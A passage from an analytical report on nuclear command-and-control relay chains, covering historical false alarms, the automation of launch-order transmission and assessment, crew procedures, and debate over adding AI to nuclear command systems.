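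The duty to refuse illegal orders is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Military law presumes that orders are lawful, and lawyers have reviewed the prepared strike plans in advance. A launch crew sees only a plan number and a set of codes, so it has almost no basis for calling an order illegal. In practice, the duty falls on the commander of STRATCOM and the few other people who might be on the call with the president. Lewis and colleagues ask how long the world can rely on individual judgment and whether people in every nuclear-armed country would be as cautious.

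Feaver, who also testified in 2017, distinguished between cases where the president wakes the military and cases where the military wakes the president. If a president demanded a strike without any warning of attack, officers would have reason for suspicion and time to object. If they had woken the president to report incoming missiles, an order to retaliate would look lawful to everyone on the call, even if the warning was false. Officers are therefore least likely to refuse a mistaken order when their own warning system caused the mistake.

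## Case reports: dangers caused by slow or faulty relays

In June 1980 the American warning system twice in four days reported missile attacks that no sensor had detected. The radars and satellites were working properly, but faulty equipment that relayed NORAD's findings to the other command posts generated the false reports.

### False missiles in a routine message

NORAD constantly sent messages to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon's command center and its alternate in Maryland to check that the lines were open. Hart and Goldwater explain that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When a 46-cent chip failed in the device that assembled the messages, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, and the command posts received different numbers. NORAD could not see what it was sending. Its own screens got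 their data by another route and never showed a false missile, as Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

The fault first appeared on May 28, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and a display in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. On June 3 the false numbers kept coming back. The times below come from a 2023 reconstruction by Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which took the hour from Hart and Goldwater and most of the minutes from a NORAD talking paper in the National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*.

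| Eastern time, June 3 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared, and crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
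| 2:39 | The Pentagon opens a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Officers stopped the alarm by comparing the information they had. The displays fed directly by the sensors were empty, the command posts had different numbers, and the numbers made no sense as an attack. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles, all of which had already landed. Hart and Goldwater write that every command post reached the right conclusion within minutes, and that SAC's staff had telephoned NORAD about the first display. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project found no other account of that call. Whether or not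 the call took place, the contrary evidence was available almost from the start, and the next half hour added little.

That half hour is hard to defend. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project considers this explanation far too generous, since a conference at that level triggers its own precautions. One of these was the take-off of the Pacific aircraft, which Hart and Goldwater place after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. By NORAD's own times, the aircraft took off three minutes before that confirmation. The president's emergency aircraft had also taxied into position near Washington before a senior watch officer told the crew to hold, according to a Pentagon fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

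SAC had acted without waiting for any conference. The first conference on June 3 opened 14 minutes after the first false display. By Marsh's figures, a missile from a submarine off the coast would have landed after about 12 minutes. The conference therefore came too late to hold back the bomber crews, and in a real attack the delay could have used up all the decision time. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether officers busy hunting for the source of stray data would have recognized a real attack that followed it. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

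NORAD helped cause the second alarm when its engineers put the computers back into the June 3 configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. They also installed a program to catch it, but when the fault returned on the afternoon of June 6, the program missed it. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and within two minutes SAC had again sent its crews to start their engines. This time NORAD formally rejected the data after three and a half minutes, compared with 29 on June 3, and the Pentagon closed its conference half a minute later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, noted that the alarm had stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference. The officers now knew the equipment was unreliable, which probably saved more time than any change in procedure. Even so, SAC took 17 minutes to end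 its alert.

No bomber took off on either day, and starting an engine is easy to reverse. Hart and Goldwater thought SAC's precaution prudent and denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. But journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. The National Security Archive reports that a defense official could only hope the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

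The repairs made some parts of the chain faster and another part slower. Until a review of the whole system was finished, the command centers kept open a telephone link called "Voice Tell", which let an officer at one center immediately contradict a false display at another. NORAD took the missile numbers out of its line-check message and gave its staff a screen showing what they were transmitting. According to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors, changes of this kind should prevent a repeat. SAC's duty officer had previously been instructed to alert the crews on any indication of attack. After a false alarm that had spread before any check could stop it, officials deliberately added a delay at this step, where the chain had moved fastest. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting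 the crews.

Soviet equipment also produced false messages, including at least one order. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that automatically sent about thirty command centers of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one, at division level, obeyed, and the others recognized the order as an error. In January 1978, a radar commander in the Far East was showing the equipment to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The report of a simulated Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff, and the warning army's command center called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

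### Four minutes of silence in 1961

NORAD sent line-check messages so that officers at a command post that heard nothing could tell whether there was nothing to report or the line was dead. In late 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, SAC had learned how dangerous that uncertainty could be.

*4-Minute Nightmare*, a Washington Star story (Fryklund, 1962), reports that a signal board in Omaha lit up at about five in the morning, indicating a problem with the northern early-warning radars. Destroying those radars would have been a logical first move in a Soviet attack. SAC's officers tried to check with air defense headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead as well. There were duplicate and even triplicate circuits, so in theory they could not all fail together. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, picked up the red telephone that connected him to every SAC base and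 ordered the alert bombers to their runways.

Contact returned after just over four minutes, and the radars were unharmed. SAC still let the bombers continue to the runways as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's order, half of SAC's bomber force was waiting to take off.

The designers had tried to prevent this. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's account of the radar network, describes two separate routes from Thule in Greenland. One used 1,950 miles of submarine cable to Newfoundland and then microwave relays across Canada and the United States. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and Labrador, and had been fully operational for only about two months. Both ended in Colorado Springs, which passed the data on to SAC. Fryklund reported that the backup lines all met at one point, and that the trouble had occurred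 there.

Later accounts disagree about the details. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, dates the failure to November 24, attributes it to a telephone technician's mistake at a microwave link near Colorado Springs, and says SAC used short-wave radio to find out that nothing had happened. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes the failure to an AT&T switch and says a bomber's direct contact with one of the radar sites prevented a response. Fryklund mentions neither radio nor bomber, and in his account the lines simply came back. The bomber's role is plausible, since SAC began regular airborne patrols that month and sent some to watch the Thule radar. All three accounts trace the failure to one point in a network that was supposed to have several independent paths.

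A four-minute wait would have been enough to resolve this alarm too, but officers had much less evidence than in the false warnings that people caught as they moved up the chain of command. At Mount Hebo in October 1979, the second radar was working and had no track, which was evidence against an attack. In 1961 the radars' silence could have meant either that no missiles were coming or that the radars had been destroyed. The fault had also cut the telephone lines that officers would normally have used to find out. With perhaps 15 minutes between radar detection and impact, Power could not wait long for an explanation.

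Even after take-off, the bombers would have turned back under the Positive Control system unless they received a further order to proceed. Fryklund put the time available for checking at two hours or more. A complete communications failure during the flight would therefore have brought the bombers home, even though lost contact at Omaha had sent them to the runways, because SAC's procedures treated it as a possible sign of attack.

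### Norway's notice

On December 21, 1994, Norway's foreign ministry sent the embassies in Oslo a note about a program of scientific rocket launches (text in Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2005). The note named a Black Brant XII, "a four stage configuration", and listed where each stage would fall. The launch could take place on any morning between January 15 and February 10, depending on scientific conditions. The ministry asked the embassies to inform their national authorities and added that no reply was necessary.

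The rocket went up on January 25, 1995, 35 days after the note. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula tracked it climbing towards about 1,500 kilometers, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm. Podvig thinks the note most likely never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the warning system's command center either. Somebody may instead have filed it as routine. Norway had launched more than 600 rockets from the site, and a reader could easily have missed that this one would be much larger than any before.

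Five weeks was ample time for the note to get from Oslo to a radar station, but it did not ask for a reply, so nobody in Norway could tell that it had gone astray. A daily message confirming the launch time might also have helped, since without one the operators would have had to remember the notice for almost four weeks. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

Accounts conflict on how dangerous the alarm became. In the usual version, Russian nuclear forces went on alert and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorize a launch. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, repeats this version in a history feature. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase to confer with his generals and follow the rocket's path. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects other accounts, including one from a former CIA official who called the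 incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, also believed the alarm had reached the briefcase, but wrote that it was over in minutes and reportedly never reached the launch crews.

Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase that day. None of the knowledgeable and disinterested people who have discussed it confirmed that it was active, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated it to Yeltsin a day later. The Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that Moscow wanted to remind the world of its nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was going badly. When Russia Matters asked him to rate the danger, Podvig gave it three out of ten. Barrett and colleagues could find only this false warning in which a leader considered a nuclear response, but if Podvig is right, Yeltsin may not have considered one. The failure to deliver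 the notice is better established than the reported events in the Kremlin.

### Hawaii's 38 minutes

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency falsely warned residents that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the first findings of an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks. At 8:05 a.m., a supervisor began an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." At 8:07, one officer, who later reported hearing only that sentence, chose the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The other officers understood that it was an exercise, but no rule required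 the sender to check with any of them.

Most broadcasters' equipment and all four national wireless carriers passed on the 2018 Hawaii false missile alert within seconds. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the system does not let them question whether an alert is genuine. In 1971, many radio stations had carried on with their programs when the national warning center sent the wrong tape. By 2018, automatic forwarding had removed most of that friction, and an alert sent with a single click reached people's telephones in about a minute.

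The correction spread much more slowly. The agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, and at 8:12 the staff cancelled it. But a cancellation only stops equipment from repeating a message. It does not recall alerts already on people's screens or send an all-clear. The agency then telephoned broadcasters and county officials while worried callers jammed its lines. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), Representative Tulsi Gabbard checked with the Hawaii National Guard and announced the false alarm on Twitter at 8:19, a minute before the agency did. The governor repeated the agency's notice at 8:24 and later explained that he had not known his Twitter password.

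The staff could have sent a correction over the alert system itself, but they had no procedure or prepared text for one. According to ABC7's report on the official findings, they also believed they had to consult FEMA, the federal emergency agency, first. They reached FEMA at 8:30, on the second attempt, and needed 45 seconds to agree on the type of message. An official began writing the correction at 8:31, and it went out at 8:45.

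The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* describes 38 minutes of confusion, fear and uncertainty after a false missile alert. No weapons crew was waiting for the message, so nobody came close to a launch, and U.S. Pacific Command already knew there was no missile. The most useful comparison for a relay chain is that the error took two minutes to send and 38 to correct through the same system. The Hawaii agency now requires two officers to approve every alert, which slows an error slightly, and has written a template for corrections, which should make them much faster.

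### Letters in the missile crisis

Slow communications can also prolong a crisis even without a false warning. In *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) hinted at a way out of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Soviet Union would not need its missiles in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on October 26. The embassy's cable with the translation is marked 7 p.m., more than two hours later. By the usual account, the full text reached Washington nearly 12 hours after the embassy received the letter.

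By the next morning Moscow radio was broadcasting a second, harsher message that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had barely studied the first offer and now had to guess which of the two represented the Soviet position. The leaders' letters were moving more slowly than events in Cuba, where Soviet officers shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft the same day without approval from Moscow.

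Both governments turned to public broadcasting because it was quicker than diplomacy. On October 28, Kennedy accepted the Soviet announcement that the missiles would be withdrawn, "even though the official text has not yet reached me" (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). The White House released his reply to the press at 4:35 p.m., and the cable carrying it to Moscow is timestamped 28 minutes later.

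Faster messages would not always have been better that week. Kennedy and his advisers used the first days of the crisis to talk themselves out of an immediate air strike, and slow diplomacy may have given Khrushchev similar time to reconsider. But the hours an embassy spent translating and encoding a letter gave neither leader anything new to consider.

The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened that August. The hotline was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not the red telephone often pictured in popular accounts. It carried written text because a leader speaking through a hurried interpreter might be misunderstood or say something rash. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated. The hotline cut transmission time from hours to minutes but still left time to write and read each message carefully.

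### Authority given in advance

A government that doubts its communications will work in a war has to decide what its forces should do if no order arrives. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers and later missiles threatened to destroy Washington before the president could speak to anyone. Eisenhower responded by authorizing some uses of nuclear weapons in advance. A 1956 authorization covered air defense weapons, and he approved a broader one in 1957. By the end of 1959, senior commanders had instructions allowing them to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to get his decision.

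These instructions were secret for decades. Kennedy left them in force, and Lyndon Johnson approved a revised version in 1964. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a commander facing a large Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if communications failed at either end. A failure of this kind occurred that November, when General Power, who probably held such authority, lost contact with the radars and with NORAD at the same moment. He did not use the authority, and nothing in Fryklund's story suggests that he considered doing so. Four minutes of silence fell far short of the attack that the instructions required.

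Even if a very slow chain relieves the pressure on a leader, it makes the country safer only if the decision stays with the leader. A government that fears losing its forces may give advance authority to people further down the chain, who have less information about the crisis and may have even less time.

The Soviet Union addressed the same problem more cautiously. Podvig describes a reserve command post that could send the launch order if the leaders had already issued a preliminary command, nuclear explosions had been confirmed, and contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's command center had been lost. Rockets carrying radio transmitters could then relay the order directly to the silos. A communications failure alone would have met the last of these conditions, which is why the requirement for confirmed explosions mattered so much. Officials discussed a fully automatic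 mode in the 1980s, but it never had enough support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Even without it, a few officers in a bunker might have had to decide for the whole country, and Podvig writes that outsiders don't know how much freedom they had.

In the 1950s and 1960s, fear of losing its bombers on the ground led SAC to another risky practice, keeping some of them in the air with nuclear weapons aboard. The United States stopped these flights in 1968, after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule and scattered plutonium over the ice. A background note from 1980, published by the National Security Archive, explains that warning had by then become good enough to get bombers off the ground in time. Better warning probably didn't end the flights, but it made it easier not to resume them, which avoided the risk of another nuclear-armed bomber crashing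 abroad.

Faster and more reliable links can therefore remove a danger as well as a safety margin. Reliability matters more than speed in deciding whether to give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. A president who can still reach the forces after the first explosions has little reason to let commanders decide alone, even if the order takes several minutes to arrive. Making a link ten seconds faster would not have changed Eisenhower's calculation if an attack would still have destroyed the link.

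### Which message was late

In the cases where delay helped, an officer held back a false report while better information came in. At Mount Hebo and during the Kurile launches, the officers had working sensors to watch as they waited. Where delay did harm, it usually held up the better information. Norway's notice, Hawaii's correction and Khrushchev's letter would all have reduced the danger if they had arrived sooner.

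The June 1980 false alarm fits neither group neatly. The false numbers and the evidence against them reached SAC at almost the same time, but SAC's rules required the duty officer to act on the numbers without consulting the evidence. The crews would not have had to run to their aircraft if the display had been slower, or if the officer had looked sooner at the screen beside it. Looking sooner would not have reduced decision time in a real attack.

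The total time a relay takes is a poor measure of its safety, because an engineer could double the speed of every link without changing the order in which a false report and its correction arrive. Voice Tell changed that order by letting officers talk over an open telephone line while the computers were still sending false missile reports.

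## Official records: how sending launch orders was automated

The American military built much of its first nuclear command network between 1954 and 1960. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history prepared for the Secretary of Defense, describes the main effort of those years as an attempt to speed up reaction while keeping the systems reliable. It also lists what such a network had to do: keep track of the weapons, detect and assess an attack, send launch orders, stay in contact with the forces afterwards, find out how well the strikes had worked, and keep doing all this during a nuclear war. The list does not include catching a mistaken order, although contact with bombers after take-off would have made a recall possible.

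Later programs automated work in the command center, on the network and in the launch capsule. Removing a minute of delay in the command center matters because it leaves less time for a telephone call to stop a mistaken order before anyone releases it. Delay on the network matters very little, since a slow network would delay a cancellation too.

### In the command center

The Improved Emergency Message Automatic Transmission System (IEMATS) put computers for processing emergency action messages (EAMs) in the Pentagon and the nuclear commanders' headquarters. According to a military fact sheet of the same name, it gave the national leadership fast, direct routes to those commanders and could move urgent messages ahead of other traffic. The fact sheet lists known problems as "None", and it doesn't describe the manual procedure that the computers replaced or give the time they saved.

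In 1995 the Air Force advertised for a company to replace the Improved Emergency Message Automatic Transmission System (IEMATS) at its seven sites. Commerce Business Daily's *Defense IEMATS Replacement Command and Control Terminal (DIRECT)* (1995) described a fast-track program for a terminal that would automate the encoding, release, transmission, receipt and decoding of emergency action messages. Bidders needed experience with software that guides an operator through encoding on screen and connects to an electronic codebook. The Air Force wanted the terminals by fiscal year 1999 but did not field them until 2001, according to Welsh's *ESC ensures continued sustainment of vital nuclear C3 program*. The program manager told Welsh that all emergency messages to the nuclear forces originate at these terminals.

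The Federation of American Scientists page *Improved Emergency Message Automated Transmission System (IEMATS)* describes DIRECT as a faster and more accurate way to send orders but gives no figure for the time saved.

The planners considered only a narrow range of errors. The software had to meet the Joint Chiefs' standards for the probability that a message arrives correctly and the probability that an error in it goes undetected. Both standards concern garbled text, so they do not cover mistakes like the emergency message of 1971, which was sent in error but was not garbled.

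DIRECT included a human check that might catch such a mistake. FAS reports that two or more people can review every message and that the terminal sends nothing until two people release it. A second person might have stopped the 1971 message or Hawaii's false alert in 2018. The terminal sped up message handling but also enforced a deliberate pause before release. During that pause, the second person can check that the message matches the president's order. The check does not cover whether a false warning prompted that order.

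### On the network

In 1961 General Power sent SAC's alert bombers to their runways by telephone. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) added an automatic data network that could deliver orders as printed text. It began as the SAC Control System, which Wainstein and colleagues single out for its false starts and technical problems. A briefing published by FAS dates its first use to 1963 and a major update to 1988, while Task & Purpose, a military news site, dates its full operation to January 1968. FAS's *Strategic Automated Command Control System* describes it as the primary network for sending Emergency Action Messages (EAMs) to commanders in the field.

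In 2016 the GAO found that SACCS still ran on an IBM computer from a line introduced in 1976, and that spare parts were hard to find. A Pentagon spokeswoman told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that the military kept using it because "it still works". In June 2019 the Air Force replaced the system's eight-inch floppy disks with solid-state storage. The official reason was obsolescence, and there is no sign that the new storage removed a human step from the relay chain.

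By the 1980s, officials wanted the network to keep working after the first explosions, as well as to send orders quickly. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (1981) describes the new doctrine behind this requirement, which held that a force capable only of prompt, large-scale retaliation was no longer enough to deter the Soviet Union.

Air Force Space Command's *Extremely High Frequency (EHF) Capability for the ICBM Launch Control Centers* (1997) shows how hard it was to make communications both fast and able to survive an attack. SACCS was fast but depended on vulnerable land lines. Low-frequency radio with buried antennas would survive but was extremely slow. One older satellite link would fail early because nuclear explosions disturb radio signals. The Air Force therefore wanted a new satellite terminal with at least a 90 percent probability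 of receiving a message correctly, and ideally 99 percent. The terminal had to find its satellite again without an operator's help after a brief loss of signal, and the crew had to be able to operate it while strapped into their chairs.

The planners mainly argued that an enemy had to believe launch orders would get through. This is a good reason to automate a network. A link that survives an attack also makes it less tempting to give commanders launch authority in advance.

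### In the launch capsule

Delay in the capsule could protect more because a cancellation can arrive while the crew is still working on the order. The Air Force rebuilt this part of the chain in the 1990s.

*Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), contributed by Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, describes the older Minuteman capsule. Orders came over a SAC loudspeaker and from printers in the communications racks. Crews had radios and telephones for other purposes, but the SAC loudspeaker had no handset or call button. Cannon explains that "no response was necessary. You just did it." A crew with doubts would have had to ask about them on another line.

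The Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) consoles replaced this equipment in 50 Minuteman launch centers in the mid-1990s. The two officers, who had sat about 12 feet apart, now sat side by side. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a history of the program, the console collects messages from radio, satellite and land lines, removes duplicates, sounds an alarm and shows the text on a screen. Before REACT, an officer had to gather printed copies from three racks.

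The published figures for the time REACT saves cover retargeting, not launching. *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, a page on a Minuteman history site, reports that retargeting the whole force took about 20 hours with the older equipment and takes less than ten with REACT. FAS's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* reports that some retargeting tasks went from 30 or 40 minutes to a few minutes. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *The Minuteman III legacy* says REACT also significantly shortened the launch timeline, but gives no number.

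At least one veteran doubts that launches became faster. In a comment on Nuclear Companion, a former crew commander wrote that the older crews would easily have beaten the REACT crew in a training video, and that the deputy could reach the printed messages without sliding the chair along its rail. This is one person's opinion, possibly influenced by professional pride, but it is hard to dismiss without timings of both consoles.

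The Air Force chose speed knowingly. In August 1986, SAC stated that it needed to reduce crews' reaction time because of the growing Soviet threat, and to aim at more mobile targets. In a second statement, in November 1987, SAC complained that years of piecemeal additions had caused "task saturation, confusion and the potential for error, particularly in a crisis situation". SAC had partly created this problem in the 1970s, when it cut the number of Minuteman crew members by a third and let one officer sleep during the shift, but kept adding equipment.

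So SAC did consider friction, but saw it as a cause of mistakes. This is reasonable, since the old teletype messages were notoriously smudged, and an overworked officer trying to read one is not checking whether the order makes sense. But SAC seems to have been thinking of crews who might mishandle a valid order. The published summaries of its two statements do not mention orders that nobody should have sent or cancellations that need time to arrive.

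The new software may also have removed a small check. An officer holding three printed copies of a message could notice that one was different. Software can compare copies more reliably, but the officer would learn of a difference only if the designers made the software report it instead of discarding a copy. It is unclear from public descriptions whether REACT reports such differences.

### What crews still do by hand

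Public sources are unclear about whether REACT decodes orders for the crew. Nuclear Companion describes much of the message processing as automatic, but in its reconstruction of a launch the officers decode and authenticate the order themselves. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), which cover REACT, require both crew members to authenticate an order before they send a command to unlock or launch a missile.

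It is also unclear whether an order can pass from the message screen to the missiles without action by the crew. FAS writes that the part of the console that receives messages passes instructions to the part that controls the weapons. Another former crew commander, also commenting on Nuclear Companion, says that no electronic link lets the message processor start or stop a launch. The second account fits better with the safety rules and with a design in which each officer's keyboard can connect to only one of the two processors at a time. FAS may have meant only targeting instructions.

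The remaining steps need two people, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* confirms. According to Nuclear Companion's reconstruction from unclassified sources, the console generates six random letters before it unlocks a missile and shows three to each officer, who must type them in. To launch, the officers must then operate four switches within two seconds of one another. The 1996 rules limit the display timer in the unlocking step to one second and the entry timer to four seconds. These short limits are presumably a safeguard against one person doing both officers' jobs.

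If only one crew votes to launch, the rules also require the missile to wait at least 30 minutes, or six hours on one version of the system, so that other crews have time to notice and block the command. The delay protects against a rogue crew and ends as soon as a second crew votes to launch. It would therefore not protect against a mistaken order that reached the whole squadron with valid codes.

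The launch sequence may not have become much shorter overall. Knight-Boyle's figures from 2025 add up to about three minutes, the same as Marsh's shorter estimate from 1985, made before REACT and DIRECT were introduced. Both estimates are too rough to rule out a saving of half a minute.

If automation did save a full minute and the president used it to wait, Barrett and colleagues' formula and most likely values imply that about a quarter fewer false alarms would be unresolved at the deadline. If the minute was cut from the crews' work in the capsule, a cancellation would also have one minute less to reach them. Nobody has good evidence on which effect matters more.

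### How Strategic Command scores its crews

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly released STRATCOM instruction on testing from June 2020. The military services must estimate the probability of success, which STRATCOM defines as crews receiving a valid emergency action message (EAM) and carrying out every necessary action within a required time limit. The timeline runs from the message's transmission to the weapon's release and includes decoding and authentication. If feasible, every flight test begins with an exercise EAM.

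A crew that stopped to question an order and missed the time limit would presumably lower the score. The score does not count stopping a mistaken order as a success. Hayes makes a related criticism of STRATCOM's calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target, which assumes the order was properly issued and covers only the weapon's performance after that. The instruction covers reliability, and other rules cover safety, so it would be unfair to conclude from it that STRATCOM ignores mistaken orders.

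These reporting rules could affect how officials judge a new console or network. The services must report each change in command procedures and its effect on the weapon's ability to complete its mission. A change that saved 30 seconds would probably count as an improvement, and the rules wouldn't require anyone to report whether the delay had been useful.

### From sealed packets to Signal

The Soviet command chain relied more on paper. Under Monolit, a system introduced in the late 1960s, headquarters sent a coded signal and officers at the missile units opened sealed packets of instructions. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on the memories of Soviet nuclear communications officer Valery Yarynich, describes nervous officers losing time in drills as they cut the packets open with scissors. Monolit also had no way to cancel an order.

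The Soviet Signal system came into use in the 1970s. It sent a small set of commands electronically and could also send a cancellation. Later versions extended the electronic link closer to the launchers. The designers wanted speed and central control, but outsiders do not know how many minutes this saved or whether the designers discussed losing time to check orders.

Officers struggling with scissors are a clear example of unplanned friction, which the designers deliberately removed. Yet the lost seconds could hardly have protected anyone, because headquarters could not cancel an order. The Signal system was faster and also made a mistaken order easier to stop. The American system also has cancellations. According to Nuclear Companion, a partly declassified Joint Chiefs manual lists 11 kinds of message for ordering nuclear strikes and six for ending them.

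Automation also made new mistakes possible, such as the false combat-alert order that Soviet equipment sent in the mid-1970s. Perimeter, the reserve system with the radio-transmitting rockets, could bypass the launch crews.

### New equipment and artificial intelligence

All the programs described so far use software that follows fixed rules to route messages, remove duplicates and correct garbled text. REACT's programmers wrote its software in Ada, a language from the early 1980s, for a computer with a 100-megabyte hard disk. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that any of these systems learns from data, as modern AI does.

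There is little public evidence that AI is used between the president and the crews. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They also mention progress in using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's leaders have called for AI to monitor networks and give commanders an advantage in making decisions, while promising that humans will stay in control. A program that looks for network intruders does not replace a human step in sending an order, though it could delay or block a real message if it mistook it for an attack.

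The most open argument for automating further comes from outside the official programs. Lowther, who had helped design courses for the Air Force's NC3 center, argued in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that faster weapons were shrinking the time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order, and that modernized equipment might not save enough of it. Lowther and a coauthor had proposed four alternatives, one of which was an AI-based command system. Lowther accepted that such a system would make mistakes, as people do, and wanted layers of protection around it. The aim was to give leaders more time, but any human step that AI replaced might have been one of those layers.

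The current modernization looks much less radical. The Navy is replacing the E-6B relay aircraft with the E-130J, and the Air Force is replacing its airborne command posts. Public descriptions of the effort emphasize old equipment, survival in a nuclear war and defense against hackers more than saving minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* summarizes an earlier GAO review of seven programs, which found capability gaps, a delay of several years to satellite terminals for bombers, and unfunded later stages. Auditors usually raise such concerns, and here they treat late equipment as the problem.

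New networks may still behave differently from old ones. Hayes points out that the new ones can switch to backups and reroute messages automatically, and that the 2020 testing rules have no measures for the ways such software can fail. An error in that software would be especially serious if it blocked a cancellation after the launch order had gone through.

General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months but could not really explain why. Engineers had built the system 50 years earlier, with many different pathways and structures, and most of it would need replacing within about a decade. If its commander could not explain why the system worked so well, engineers replacing its obsolete parts could easily remove a useful delay as well.

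### What the records weighed

| Program | Work that became faster | Published time saved | Was speed a stated aim? | Did the public record weigh lost checking time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMATS | Processing and routing EAMs | None found | Yes | No mention |
| DIRECT | Encoding, sending and decoding in command centers | None found | Yes, along with accuracy | No mention, but two people must release each message |
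| SACCS | Sending orders to bases and launch centers | None found | Yes at first, but not for the 2019 update | No mention |
| 1997 satellite terminal plan | Receiving orders during an attack | None found | Yes, along with survival | No mention |
| REACT | Collecting messages and changing targets | Retargeting the force fell from 20 hours to under 10, with no figure for launching | Yes | No, though SAC discussed confusion as a cause of error |
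| Monolit to Signal | Getting instructions to the crews | None found | Probably | Unknown, but Signal added a cancellation |
| Current NC3 modernization | Mainly network connections | None found | Less prominent than survival and security | No mention in public descriptions |

For most of these programs, officials deliberately made the chain faster and openly gave their reasons. The public record is consistent with the claim that they did not count lost checking time as a drawback, but this is weak evidence because so many of the records are secret. For example, STRATCOM removed many of the numerical standards from the instruction that Hayes obtained, and the full studies behind REACT may contain discussions that the published summaries leave out.

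In REACT's case, there is good evidence that safety specialists examined the new equipment. The Air Force can change its missile safety rules only after formal safety studies and reviews. The 1996 edition of the rules added REACT and temporarily required numbered seals on several parts, including the processor that handles incoming messages, evidently out of concern about tampering.

The resulting 1996 rules deal in detail with stolen codes, broken seals and officers acting alone. If a crew sees signs of a launch command without having received an authenticated order, it must immediately try to block the launch. This duty ends once the crew has an authenticated order, and the rules contain no instruction to wait in case the order was a mistake.

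## Official records: how assessing warnings is being automated

The programs that send launch orders follow fixed rules, but some newer software for assessing warnings learns from data. This software is meant for the part of the relay chain where people caught the false alarms of the Cold War.

### One picture on several screens

Computers changed how warnings were assessed long before machine learning did. During the 1970s NORAD developed a networked system that processed sensor data centrally and sent the results to displays at the main command posts. Officers in different places could then discuss the same information without reading numbers to each other over the telephone. The drawback became obvious in November 1979, when the network displayed a simulated attack at several command posts at once.

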